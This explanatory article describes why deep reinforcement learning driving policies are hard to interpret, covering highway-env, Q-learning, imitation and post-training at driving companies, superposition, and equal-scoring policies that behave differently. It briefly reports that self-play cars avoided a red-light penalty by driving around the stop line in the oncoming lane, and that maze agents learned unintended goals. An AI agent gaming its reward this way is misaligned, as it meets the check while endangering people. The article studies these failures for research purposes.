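# The black-box problem in deep reinforcement learning policies and its consequences for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving

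## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and in what sense is it a black box?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects the actions through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the numbers in that chain to increase the rewards. The resulting rule, which maps the agent's observations to actions, is called its policy. Researchers have trained such policies to play Go and StarCraft II, move robot arms and drive simulated cars. They can usually measure how well a policy performs, but it is much harder to work out why it takes one action rather than another. This difficulty is called the black-box problem, and it matters most in uses where a wrong action can injure someone, such as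 driving.

### From a driving decision to a policy

A car is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). Another car is 25 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 15 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the cars will collide in 2.5 seconds unless the faster one slows down or changes lane.

Agents in highway-env, a driving simulator maintained by the Farama Foundation, face decisions like this one repeatedly. Each decision starts from a state, a description of the agent's situation. In highway-env, the state is a small table, whose layout is described on the foundation's *Observations* page. It has one row for the agent's own car and one for each nearby vehicle. Each row holds five numbers: a 1 to mark a real vehicle, the position along and across the road, and the speed in each of those two directions. The simulator gives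 the other vehicles' positions and speeds relative to the agent's car and rescales them. If 100 metres and 20 metres per second each count as 1, the slower car, 25 metres ahead and travelling 10 metres per second slower than the agent, becomes the row 1, 0.25, 0, −0.5, 0.

The default table has five rows, and the simulator's source code, published by the Farama Foundation, leaves out vehicles behind the agent's car unless the user asks for them. The table is therefore a partial view of the true state, called an observation. A real car also has to work from observations, because its sensors never cover everything.

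The agent then picks one of the five actions listed on the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or make no change. Conventional hand-written controllers steer and accelerate the vehicle to carry out that choice.

The agent receives a reward after each action. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, a collision counts −1 by default, driving at full speed +0.4 and driving in the rightmost lane +0.1; the simulator then rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. The developers deliberately left following distance out of the reward. On the foundation's *Rewards* page, they explain that they want to specify as little as possible and let adequate driving emerge from learning. An agent should learn to keep a safe gap because the car in front could brake at any time, and a crash would lower its reward.

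A good driver gives up a little speed now to avoid a crash later, and the mathematics has to allow for that. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from the present onwards, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The example agent in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide uses a discount factor of 0.8 and makes one decision per second. A reward five seconds away is therefore multiplied by about a third, and one ten seconds away by about a tenth.

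Invented but realistic rewards show how this determines the motorway decision. Suppose the car keeps its speed, receives a reward of 0.9 in each of the next two seconds, and then crashes. The crash gives a reward of 0 and ends the run, so the return is 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.62. If the car instead slows down and receives 0.7 every second from then on, the return approaches 0.7 / (1 − 0.8) = 3.5. Slowing down therefore has the higher return, even though its reward is lower in each second before the crash.

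The agent cannot add up future rewards that it has not yet received, so it has to estimate them. A value function is such an estimate. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state-value function $V(s)$, the return to expect from state $s$, from the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in that state. Both depend on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, improves its estimates with this update:

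$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose the current estimate of the value of slowing down is 3.0. The car slows, receives a reward of 0.7, and arrives in a new state $s'$ whose best action has an estimated value of 3.5. Based on this step, slowing down appears to be worth 0.7 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.5. The algorithm moves the estimate from 3.0 part of the way towards 3.5, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far.

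If there were only a few states, a program could store these estimates in a table. Traffic has far too many, so a Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network to compute the estimates. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes how the network takes in the state and outputs one value for each possible action, and how the policy is to take the action with the highest value. Other algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, train a network to output the probability of each action directly.

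### What the numbers contain

The example agent in the Farama Foundation's guide is a small DQN. Its input is the table of five vehicles with five features each, or 25 numbers. These pass through two layers of 256 units each to five outputs, one per action. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, its bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

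| Step | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 inputs to 256 units | 6,400 | 256 | 6,656 |
| 256 units to 256 units | 65,536 | 256 | 65,792 |
| 256 units to 5 outputs | 1,280 | 5 | 1,285 |
| Whole network | 73,216 | 517 | 73,733 |

Training takes 20,000 decisions, or about five and a half hours of simulated driving. The Farama Foundation reports that this took about 25 minutes on a laptop. Anyone can then open the file, print all 73,733 parameters, feed in the motorway scene and follow the arithmetic to the end. The five outputs might show slowing down at 3.5 and moving left at 3.4, so the choice was close. But the outputs only rank the actions and don't show why they rank that way. No parameter represents a safe distance, and no group of parameters is labelled "car ahead".

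Compare a rule that a programmer might write for the same car:

*If the time to collision with the vehicle ahead is below 3 seconds, brake.*

At 25 metres per second, the time to collision in the motorway scene is 2.5 seconds, so the car brakes. At 20 metres per second, the same gap gives 5 seconds, so it does not. A reader can predict what the rule will do at any gap and speed without running it, and can also see that it makes no provision for a car about to cut in from the next lane. If an engineer changes the threshold from 3 seconds to 4, she knows which decisions will change. In the network, changing one weight may shift the values of all five actions across many scenes, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which decisions will change.

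Written rules also have drawbacks. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control*, point out that developers of early autonomous vehicles had to tune such rules by hand, through simulation and field tests, and that the rules worked poorly in new situations. Developers had good reasons to turn to learning, but they lost a document that states what the car will do.

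"Black box" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because in engineering it usually means a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inside is not. Anyone who has the highway policy's file can see all the numbers inside it, but they lack a description of those numbers that is short enough for a person to understand and still true of what the network does.

### Learning from drivers, and the parts of a driving system

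A network can also learn to drive without rewards. In imitation learning, it trains on recorded pairs of observations and human actions, and each adjustment brings its output closer to what the person did. Kuutti and colleagues trace the approach to ALVINN, a 1989 system whose network had a single hidden layer of four units and learned to steer from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. A later NVIDIA network with about 250,000 parameters learned to steer in the same way. Imitation spares developers from writing a reward, but it has a weakness that reinforcement learning largely avoids. Each mistake on the road changes what the car meets next, and the network never experiences this in training because its own mistakes have no consequences there.

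Like imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning starts from expert behaviour, but it infers a reward that the behaviour would maximise and then looks for actions that score well on that reward. For example, if recorded drivers consistently slow down to keep a two-second gap, the inferred reward should penalise shorter gaps. People may be able to understand the reward, particularly if it is a weighted sum of a few named quantities, but a neural network that learns to maximise it is no easier to understand than any other.

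All of these methods can produce an opaque network, but the networks may fail for different reasons. A network trained on rewards may fail because the reward was badly chosen, while one trained by imitation may copy a human habit without the purpose behind it. Many driving networks learn mainly by imitation, so findings about reward-trained agents in a simulator do not necessarily apply to them.

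How much of the driving the network does also matters. In a modular system, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and lanes, a planner chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake. Engineers can inspect what passes between modules, so if the car hits a pedestrian who was missing from the object list, they know to start with perception. In end-to-end driving, one trained network goes from sensor data to a planned path or straight to the controls, and there may be no object list to check. NVIDIA's steering network was end-to-end, with no separate perception module. The highway policy is much closer to a planner, because the simulator gives it a perfect list of vehicles and ordinary controllers carry out its choices. Its 73,733 parameters still contain no readable rule, even though it doesn't have to handle perception or control.

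Neither the training method nor the architecture determines how much of the driving a human still has to do. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives with assistance. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over. At Level 4, it needs nobody in charge within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is allowed to operate. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* defines Level 5 as having no such limits.

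### Kinds of opacity

People call an automated system opaque when they cannot work out the reasons for its outputs. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three causes of this opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state knows how its system works but chooses not to disclose it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, when the code is available but most of the people it affects cannot read it. The third is the way learned models work at scale. Training produces a procedure that suits the machine's optimisation over many variables, and even an expert with full access cannot translate it into human reasoning.

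Secrecy, a lack of technical literacy and the opacity of learned models call for different remedies. A disclosure law can help with secrecy, and a regulator that lacks literacy can hire engineers. Neither would help with the highway policy. The Farama Foundation already publishes the simulator and the training script, but even an expert who understands every line of them is left with 73,733 numbers and no rule that explains the policy's choices. The black-box problem in deep reinforcement learning is mainly this opacity of learned models. With a commercial car, an outsider usually faces secrecy as well, and can easily blame the network when the obstacle is the company's refusal to share its logs.

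In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of European vehicle regulation, Eriksson (2026) extends Burrell's scheme to behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open, physical environment. This extension applies even to code that anyone can read, so reading a complete policy would not reveal everything about how a car will behave in traffic. The three-second braking rule is transparent, but whether it makes a road safer depends on how closely the next driver follows, how wet the surface is and how other people learn to behave around a car that brakes like that, none of which is in the code.

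### Interpretability, explanation and faithfulness

Writers often use "interpretability" and "explanation" loosely, but much of the later argument depends on the difference. A policy is interpretable if a person can follow its steps from input to action, as with the braking rule. An explanation is a separate sentence or picture about a decision, and it can accompany a policy that nobody can follow. Saulières similarly distinguishes policies that are readable by design, such as sets of rules, from explanations that researchers generate after training. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision, which a plausible explanation may fail to do.

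Suppose the highway policy slows down in the motorway scene, and a program attached to it displays the message "Slowing: vehicle ahead too close". A passenger would probably accept this explanation, but it doesn't make the network any more interpretable. To test whether the explanation is faithful, an engineer can remove the car ahead from the input and run the network again. If the policy now holds its speed, the explanation has passed one test. If the policy still slows, the explanation was wrong about the cause, which might have been a vehicle in the next lane, perhaps because in training a vehicle there usually meant dense traffic. Cheng and colleagues describe the general form of this check, in which researchers remove whatever an explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops.

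Even this simple test needs care. Highway-env sorts the vehicles in its table and puts empty rows at the bottom. If an engineer only sets the lead car's row to zero, she leaves an empty row in the middle of the table. This never occurred in training, so the network's response may reveal little about how it would respond to an open road. She also has to move up the rows below it, so that the table looks as it would if the car had never been there.

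## Do self-driving cars use reinforcement learning?

The highway policy learned entirely from rewards, but end-to-end driving networks mostly learn by copying expert driving, according to a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Where developers use reinforcement learning, they often add it afterwards to correct what imitation got wrong. At least one supplier, Momenta, says that software in production cars has been trained this way, but outsiders have little means of checking.

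### From a private road to city traffic

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how the British company Wayve trained a reinforcement learning agent in a real car. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera, had to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network chose a steering angle and a speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took over and the attempt ended. The reward was forward speed up to that moment, so the policy gained most by driving as far as possible without help.

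After 11 training attempts, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres in total, the best agent drove the whole route without intervention. It used a second network to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers. An agent that learned from the raw images took 35 attempts and still needed one intervention in its test. A car that only drove straight needed intervention about every 23 metres.

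The task was limited to one road, with a top speed of 10 kilometres per hour and no choice of route. The team could also discard an attempt if another driver wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues foresaw that a better car would need fewer rescues and so have less to learn from. A year later, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve moved on to complex city streets with a network that imitated human drivers.

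In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found that training a network to imitate 30 million examples of expert driving did not prepare it for complex situations. They added artificial mistakes to the recordings and penalized the network in training for collisions and for leaving the road. The resulting model drove a real car. It did not learn by trial and error, although the penalties resembled rewards.

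Waymo researchers added trial and error four years later. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. Its input was a description of vehicles, roads and traffic lights instead of camera images. Training increased the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

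The first term is the expected return. The second grows when the policy $\pi$ gives a higher probability to the action $a$ that the human driver took in state $s$ of the recorded data $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The reward covered only safety. It was 0 when the car was at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it fell as either gap shrank below a metre. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle, for example, that part of the reward was 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The policy had to learn everything else about normal driving from the recordings.

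The team compared four planners in simulation, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. A run of ten seconds counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. These are the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the scenes:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
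|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings only | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined planner failed 38% less often than the better imitation-only planner. Across all scenes, that imitation-only planner did slightly better and covered more ground. The simulation may have made the combined planner look worse than it was, because replayed vehicles cannot react. If the planner slows down where the human driver did not, the car behind drives into it. In a sample of failures that the researchers sorted by hand, the combined planner had 15 such collisions and the imitation-only planner had 6. Reinforcement learning alone produced a car that swerved, accelerated abruptly and often made little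 progress.

### Why imitation needs correcting, and how rewards do it

Imitation training usually measures how far a planned path lies from the recorded one, without accounting for the consequences of the difference. If a driver passed a parked van with 20 centimetres to spare, a plan that runs 30 centimetres further from the van has the same error as one that runs 30 centimetres closer, although the second would hit the van. Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem in the failures they sorted, where the imitator clipped objects 16 times and the combined planner 8 times.

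Expert recordings also contain few dangerous moments. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), a study from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, examined SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving network. In a simulator, SimLingo came close to collisions far more often than the expert in its training data had, probably because of its own small errors. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

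Yang and colleagues use the term "post-training" for any later stage that refines an imitation-trained policy. It can use corrections from a stronger teacher, comparisons between better and worse behaviour, rewards, or a check that picks among the policy's proposals while it drives. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, a project at Qualcomm, used rewards in the following steps:

1. A network trains on about 3.1 million samples of expert driving. It learns to plan a path and a speed from a camera image, the car's current speed and route directions.
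2. The network drives in 64 parallel copies of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A small added network adjusts the planned path at four points ahead, and also the speed. Its adjustments are partly random, so it tries different ones.
3. The simulator scores each run by the share of the route completed and reduces the score for lesser faults. A serious fault, such as a collision or running a red light, costs a fixed penalty and ends the run.
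4. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes adjustments more probable if they led to a higher return than the value function had predicted, and makes the others less probable. It limits the size of each change. The network then drives again, and the cycle continues for 100 million samples, or about six days.

Developers have to put a number on everything they want from the car. In *PerlAD* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Xiaomi, subtract 50 from the reward for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for a vehicle and 10 for a traffic cone. Completing the planned path adds at most 1, and another term penalises distance from the path that the recorded driver took. The following example ignores that last term and discounting. If a car pulls out ahead and the policy chooses a higher speed, it completes its path but touches the other car for one time step,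 which gives 1 − 30 = −29. At a lower speed, it covers 60% of the path safely, which gives 0.6, so training will favour the lower speed. Readers can inspect these numbers and dispute them. For example, the penalty for crossing a double solid line is 30, the same as for hitting a vehicle.

### Results from simulation

CLEAR's gains depended heavily on the test. On 36 long CARLA routes, reinforcement learning raised its driving score, which combines distance completed with deductions for infractions, from 18.43 to 39.89 out of 100. It successfully completed a quarter of the routes, up from none after imitation learning. On a benchmark of 220 short routes, it scored 86.8, against 85.1 for the imitation-trained SimLingo.

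Rewards may explain only part of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues also let SimLingo drive in CARLA, but they gave it corrections from an expert program instead of rewards, and its score on the long routes doubled from 22 to 44. The two projects started from different baselines, so the figures do not show which method is better. Both let the network practise in situations that its own driving had produced, which may matter more than whether the feedback is a reward or a correction.

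Self-play can train a driving policy without human examples. Copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulator, and each copy has to cope with the others. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the training covered 1.6 billion kilometres. The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. However, it received the positions of other road users directly, so these results don't include errors from cameras and perception software.

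Other teams may not get the same results. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's general approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. Their two policies scored 30 and 29 on a CARLA test on which GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so this was not an exact replication.

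A policy trained only against copies of itself may also drive in ways that people do not expect. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads. Some human data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps had a collision rate of 34.6% in one simulated test, and adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced it to 22.4%. Increasing the number of maps to 50,000 had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 7.6% without any human data.

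Self-play takes much more computation when the policy has to process images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) therefore used reinforcement learning only for a small teacher policy that receives exact positions. A camera-based network then drove in simulation and learned to copy what the teacher would have done, and the researchers finally adapted its perception to real images. In a photorealistic simulator, this network scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. In the most difficult category, however, the version trained on human driving scored much higher, 32.5 to 21.6.

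All these figures from 2025 and 2026 come from simulators or recorded data. Yang and colleagues list the shortage of tests on real vehicles among the field's open problems.

### What companies say they ship

Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, announced at the Beijing motor show on 25 April 2026 that its R7 "reinforcement learning world model" was entering production cars. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, so developers can train a driving policy inside its predictions. In Sina's *物理AI时代,曹旭东:Momenta希望和中国AI公司打造东方硅谷* (2026), Momenta's managers said they first pre-train the world model, then use it as a simulator, and finally run reinforcement learning inside it. Cao Xudong, the chief executive, said that recordings from customers' cars teach the model how the physical world works but contain more bad driving than good, so a later stage has to steer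 it towards good behaviour. Momenta also reported that more than 800,000 cars have its software, but that total covers all its systems, not just R7.

Cao said he could not share many details, so an outsider cannot tell what the reward penalizes, how realistic the simulated traffic is, or how much of the network the last stage changes. A passenger could not tell how the car was trained either, because a car that slows down beside a row of parked vans may have learned to do so from a penalty or from imitating thousands of careful drivers.

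Research papers don't establish which methods other companies use in the cars they ship. Lu and colleagues tested their planner against replayed traffic, but that doesn't show that Waymo's cars use it. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* describes Wayve's approach as learning from human driving, but that description dates from 2023. According to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 research model went through reinforcement learning with scores for its planned paths as rewards, but customers' cars may use a different model. Motional, another driverless-car company, has published a planner based on inverse reinforcement learning. Tesla keeps its training code and weights private, so outsiders couldn't verify any account it gave of its training.

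### How much of the opacity comes from reinforcement learning?

Most of CLEAR's parameters did not change during reinforcement learning, because Shi and colleagues froze its image encoder (about 300 million parameters) and its language model (about 500 million) to save computing power. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the network would have driven worse and been no easier to interpret.

The same is true of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real roads. Gao, Liu and colleagues describe a version with about 382 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the highway policy. They retrained about 5% of these parameters using corrections from a program with access to a map, which raised the system's score in one simulator from 0.377 to 0.907 without any reinforcement learning. GIGAFLOW's policy, which learned entirely from rewards, has only about 6 million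 parameters. Policies are therefore hard to interpret mainly because they are large neural networks, regardless of how they learned.

Reinforcement learning changes what an investigator can consult besides the weights. If an imitation-trained car does something odd, she can search the training recordings for a driver who did the same. A policy trained by self-play has no such recordings, but its written reward can sometimes explain a fault. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The team reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this behaviour, which they could explain from recordings and the reward without interpreting any weights.

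The reward did not explain all of the policy's behavior. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, GIGAFLOW treated traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy almost never ran a red light. They had no explanation for the difference.

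## Why is a learned policy hard to inspect?

Finding out why GIGAFLOW's policy almost never ran a red light would require inspecting the policy itself. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of difficulty with such policies. Some are common to machine learning in general, and others arise because an agent makes a sequence of decisions to increase a future reward. A driving network that learned only by imitation has all the difficulties of the first kind but not all of the second.

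### Difficulties that all neural networks share

A network's input can differ greatly from what a person would describe. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. A person watching the maze sees an image of 512 by 512 pixels, while the agent receives a 64 by 64 version with separate red, green and blue values, or 12,288 numbers in all. In the original version of the maze, shrinking the image made the line vanish about half the time, so an observer could easily have attributed a move to a line that was not in the agent's input. The input also has no single value for yellow. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and a low blue one, and a network can find the line using any of the three.

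The numbers inside a network are also hard to name. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) examined OpenVLA, a policy that learned from demonstrations to control a robot arm. They looked for single units that respond to one nameable fact, such as "the gripper is holding the bowl". The fact had to be true at least 90% of the times the unit was strongly active, including in runs that the researchers had not used to choose the name. No single unit passed this test, but combinations of many units did, so the information was in the network. In two other robot policies, some single units did track the arm's next movement, but information about the robot's situation was spread across more of them. Someone who checks such a network unit by unit may find out what the robot is about to do but not why.

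One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature an overlapping combination of units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. If there are more features than units, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, some units have to respond to several features. The following invented example fits three features into two units:

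| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car close ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Red light | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the two results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the pedestrian is present, the pedestrian reads 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, and the other two features read zero, so the network has stored three features in two units without error. If the car and the pedestrian are both present, the units add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the car and the pedestrian each read only 0.5. If all three features are present, both units are zero, as they are on an empty road.

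An engineer who sees −0.5 on unit 1 must also check unit 2 to tell a pedestrian from a red light. In a real layer, she may have to check hundreds of units. Features can share units well as long as few of them occur together, so rare features are natural candidates for sharing, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). This is a problem for driving because some of the rarest sights matter most.

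Much of the evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied such networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that its exact geometry would carry over. They also noted that real networks often contain both units with one clear meaning and units with several.

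### What learning from rewards adds

An investigator can at least compare the choices of a network trained by imitation with what the recorded drivers did. The maze agents had no such examples. Their only reward was 10 for reaching the line, so nothing marked any single move as right or wrong.

Q-learning gives the network a target for each action, but the target is partly the network's own estimate. In the motorway example, the target was 3.5, of which 0.7 was a reward the car had received and 2.8 came from the network's estimate for the next state. Tracing why slowing down has a high value therefore leads back to other estimates, which depended on still others at the time.

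The reason for an action also lies mostly in the future. A discount factor of 0.99 is common in reinforcement learning, and a driving policy might make ten decisions a second. The total weight on all future rewards is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^k = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on all future rewards add up to the same total as 100 undiscounted steps, so researchers call 100 steps the effective horizon. At ten steps per second, that is ten seconds of driving, or 250 metres at motorway speed. Explaining why the policy braked requires describing what it was likely to do over those ten seconds and how other drivers were likely to respond, neither of which appears in the input. Rewards beyond ten seconds still carry about 37% of the total weight, and an explanation that covered 95% of it would have to extend to about 30 seconds.

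The value function compresses all these possible futures into one number, which can hide important differences. Slowing down on the motorway had a value of 3.5. Suppose driving faster would earn 0.9 every second, which is worth 4.5 if the car doesn't crash, but carried a 22% chance of an immediate crash worth 0. Its value would also be about 3.5, so the network would give the same output for a safe choice and a reckless one. A network trained by imitation avoids this problem because it has no value function. The drivers it copied also braked because of what they expected to happen, but the network only had to learn when they braked.

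In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions also determine which situations the network learns from. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these choices can change how features share units. In their simplest task, an agent chooses between two routes and has to represent three features in two dimensions. On the first route, two of the features never occur together, so the network can store them in the same direction without confusing them. On the second route they do occur together, and the network confuses them. The agent then earns −0.5 on the second route, compared with 0 on the first, so it avoids the second route and gets little training pressure to store the features differently. With a network of the same size, it would have earned 0.5 on the second route if it had learned mainly there.

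Shi, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained neural networks with Proximal Policy Optimization. Only 4 of the 100 agents that began with a low probability of taking the better route ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 that began with a high probability. With 64 dimensions instead of 2, every agent ended up favouring the better route, whatever its starting probability. The researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect, and they acknowledge that their experiments on standard tasks do not isolate superposition as the cause. Still, two policies with the same design and the same reward can store information differently because of choices they made early in training, and the finished weights contain no record of those choices.

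Memory also makes a policy hard to inspect, because its decisions can depend on earlier observations. Saulières notes that when an agent can observe only part of its surroundings, designers often use recurrent networks, which carry numbers forward from one step to the next. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van. A second later, the camera image may look exactly like that of an empty street, but a policy with memory can still slow down. To reproduce that decision, an engineer needs not only the current image but also the preceding images or the numbers the network had carried forward. Networks trained by imitation can have memory too, so this difficulty comes from acting over time rather than from rewards.

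Finally, a reward specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. The maze agent received the same 10 points whether it found the line by its shape, its red values or its green values. The agent can also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, as long as both goals lead to the same place during training.

### Equal scores, different policies

Training a network usually starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. With a different seed, the same training program produces a different network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds.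 On ordinary photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs could not show which networks would be more accurate on pixelated ones.

These classifiers learned from labelled images, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same problem in reinforcement learning. They simplified the maze and trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps to reach a goal, while one that moved at random needed 96. They then replaced the yellow line with a green line and a yellow gem, and ran each agent through 1,000 mazes. Most agents still moved efficiently, but many usually went to the green line and others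 to the gem.

The researchers suspected that the agents had learned to find the line through different colour channels. They trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in a separate test between a yellow gem and a red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

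Some differences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. If one in 512 is the true rate, a team that trained 100 agents would have only an 18% chance of producing one like it. A maze with a few pure colours is much simpler than a street, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often such outliers occur among driving policies.

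Policies can also behave identically in every situation that their test covers and still differ inside. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate an expert in a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs before its fuel ran out. Instead of sampling test runs, they computed exactly what each policy would do in every state it could reach. On the five-job task, 82 of the policies behaved identically and always succeeded. The researchers then took five policies that had behaved identically and gave them more jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of completing all of them:

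| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The expert policy always succeeded, even with ten jobs. Gross and colleagues also ranked the ten input features by how strongly each affected a network's output. The rankings differed among the 82 policies, so the same behaviour had several possible explanations. However, the differences were often small. All 21 policies whose rankings they published had the same feature in first place, and most of the variation was in the order of the others. An engineer could hardly have predicted from such rankings that one policy would always complete seven jobs and another never would.

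Similar disagreements occur with data from real roads. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a car's action, such as steering left at normal speed, from a description of the scene. They selected models with nearly equal accuracy and found that explanations for the same predictions differed significantly between models. This happened with both neural networks and models built from decision trees, which people can read in principle. Even when people can read one model, a different explanation may also fit the data.

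Inspection results apply only to the network that the engineers examined. If a company retrained its driving policy for a software update, it would have to inspect the new version too, because that version may match the old one on every routine test and still rely on different information.

### What an explanation can be about

"Why did the car slow down?" can be a question about the car's input, its training or its general way of driving. Cheng and colleagues sort explanations of reinforcement learning policies into four groups. Applied to the motorway policy, they answer different questions and leave different gaps:

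| Subject of the explanation | Question it answers | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which numbers in the vehicle table most affected the decision? | What the policy's action was expected to lead to |
| States | Which moments in the drive mattered most for the return? | Moments unlike those in the recorded drives |
| Training data | Which past experiences most influenced this behaviour? | How the network combines them into a decision |
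| The model as a whole | What general rule does the policy follow? | Details lost if a simpler rule only approximates the network |

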